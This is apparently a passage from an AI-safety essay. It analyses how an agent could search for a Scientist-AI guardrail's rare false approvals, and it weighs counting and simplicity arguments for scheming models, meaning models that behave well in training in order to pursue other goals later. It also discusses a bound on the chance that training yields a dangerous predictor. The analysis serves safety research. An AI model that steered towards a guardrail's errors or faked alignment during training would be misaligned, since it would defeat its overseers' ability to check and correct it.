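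A small error rate is much less reassuring when an agent can search for the errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one query in a million. If an agent submits 10,000 unrelated actions, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 1%. If it tries 100 versions of each action, the chance rises to about 63%, and an agent that learns from the guardrail's answers might need far fewer attempts. Li and Teng prove theorems about the same weakness in predictors with a nearly optimal average loss.

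The convergence assumption covers the queries that arise in use, but those queries change as an agent learns what the guardrail approves. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees. With a bounded predictor, their argument therefore supports using Scientist AI to forecast and to answer typical scientific questions. A guardrail against a capable agent also needs a limit on the guardrail's worst errors, or on how far the agent can steer towards them.

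### Counting the goals that training could select

Arguments about scheming concern the kind of model that training produces. A schemer is a model that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue different goals later. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Joe Carlsmith examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

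Suppose a model pursues goals and understands that it is in training. It will behave well if it wants what its developers intend. But it may also behave well if it has almost any other long-term goal, because bad behaviour could lead the developers to change that goal. A model that behaves well for this second reason is called a schemer. Training can't easily select between the two kinds of model, and far more goals lead to scheming than match the developers' intentions. According to the counting argument, training is therefore likely to produce a schemer. A related argument is based on simplicity, since the intended goal may take many bits to specify, whereas a schemer can have whichever goal takes the fewest.

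Carlsmith argues, without relying on an exact count, that because so many goals would lead to scheming, we should take it seriously unless we have reason to think training selects against it. He puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are capable of it.

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. For example, there are 2^100 ways to label 100 unseen images as cats or dogs, and only 5,051 of them contain at most two mistakes. If every labelling were equally likely, a network would almost never get 98% right, yet networks often do. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate place for a goal and that training fills it from a list of candidates.

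Hubinger replied that one should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Short rules then have an advantage, as in Bushnaq's error bound, so this counting predicts that networks will generalise. It could also favour schemers if their goals take fewer bits to specify.

| Position | Weighting it assumes |
|---|---|
| Simplest counting argument | every goal or function counts equally |
| Hubinger | shorter programs, or functions with more parameter settings, count more |
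| Carlsmith | no exact weighting |
| Belrose and Pope | whatever real networks favour, judged by how they generalise |

Belrose and Pope's objection refutes the version of the argument with equal weights. However, good generalisation doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, because a schemer and a well-intentioned model would give the same answers on ordinary test data. Hubinger's reply explains why networks generalise, but it supports the conclusion about schemers only if a network's characteristic prior gives them substantial weight.

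The simplicity argument is strongest when reasoning carries no penalty, as under M. A schemer saves bits on its goal but has to work out that good behaviour serves that goal. Hubinger himself has noted that a preference for fast computation would count against schemers. If a model already has a million concepts, it can specify any of them in about 20 bits, so a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves at most about that much. Under M, 20 bits is still a factor of about a million in prior probability. If the schemer's reasoning doubled the running time, a speed prior would offset only one of those bits. But a network that answers in a single pass needs separate parameters for each step of the extra reasoning, and these could easily take more than 20 bits to specify. A chain of thought removes the need for many of these parameters, so longer reasoning could make scheming easier to represent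 even if the network's parameters stay the same.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper uses counting to reach the opposite conclusion about their predictor. Their safety theorem doesn't assume convergence. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R is 10^−12 and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. They expect R to be tiny because getting serious harm past the guardrail would take many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

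This estimate of R also depends on whether one counts individual errors or the rules that produce them. If 1,000 safety judgements were each wrong independently with a probability of 1/2, they would all be wrong with a probability of 2^−1000. But a single 50-bit rule, such as "rate everything on this subject as safe", could produce all 1,000 errors, and a prior based on program length would give it a weight of about 2^−50. Because predictors with low loss are themselves very rare, the share of them that follow such a rule could be much larger still. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, which could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it.

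### What each argument needs

Evidence that models stay within a bounded class would undermine only the arguments that need the exact limit.

| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Malign prior with simulated civilisations | the exact limit, or enough running time to simulate a universe |
| Malign prior with abstract reasoning about simulators | great capability, and a system that acts on such reasoning |
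| Cohen and colleagues' theorem on universal imitators | the exact limit |
| Their warning about ordinary imitators | rough closeness to people on typical data |
| Scientist AI as a forecaster | rough closeness to the posterior on typical queries |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail against capable agents | closeness on rare queries that an agent might seek out |
| Counting and simplicity arguments for scheming | great capability, and a prior that gives schemers substantial weight |
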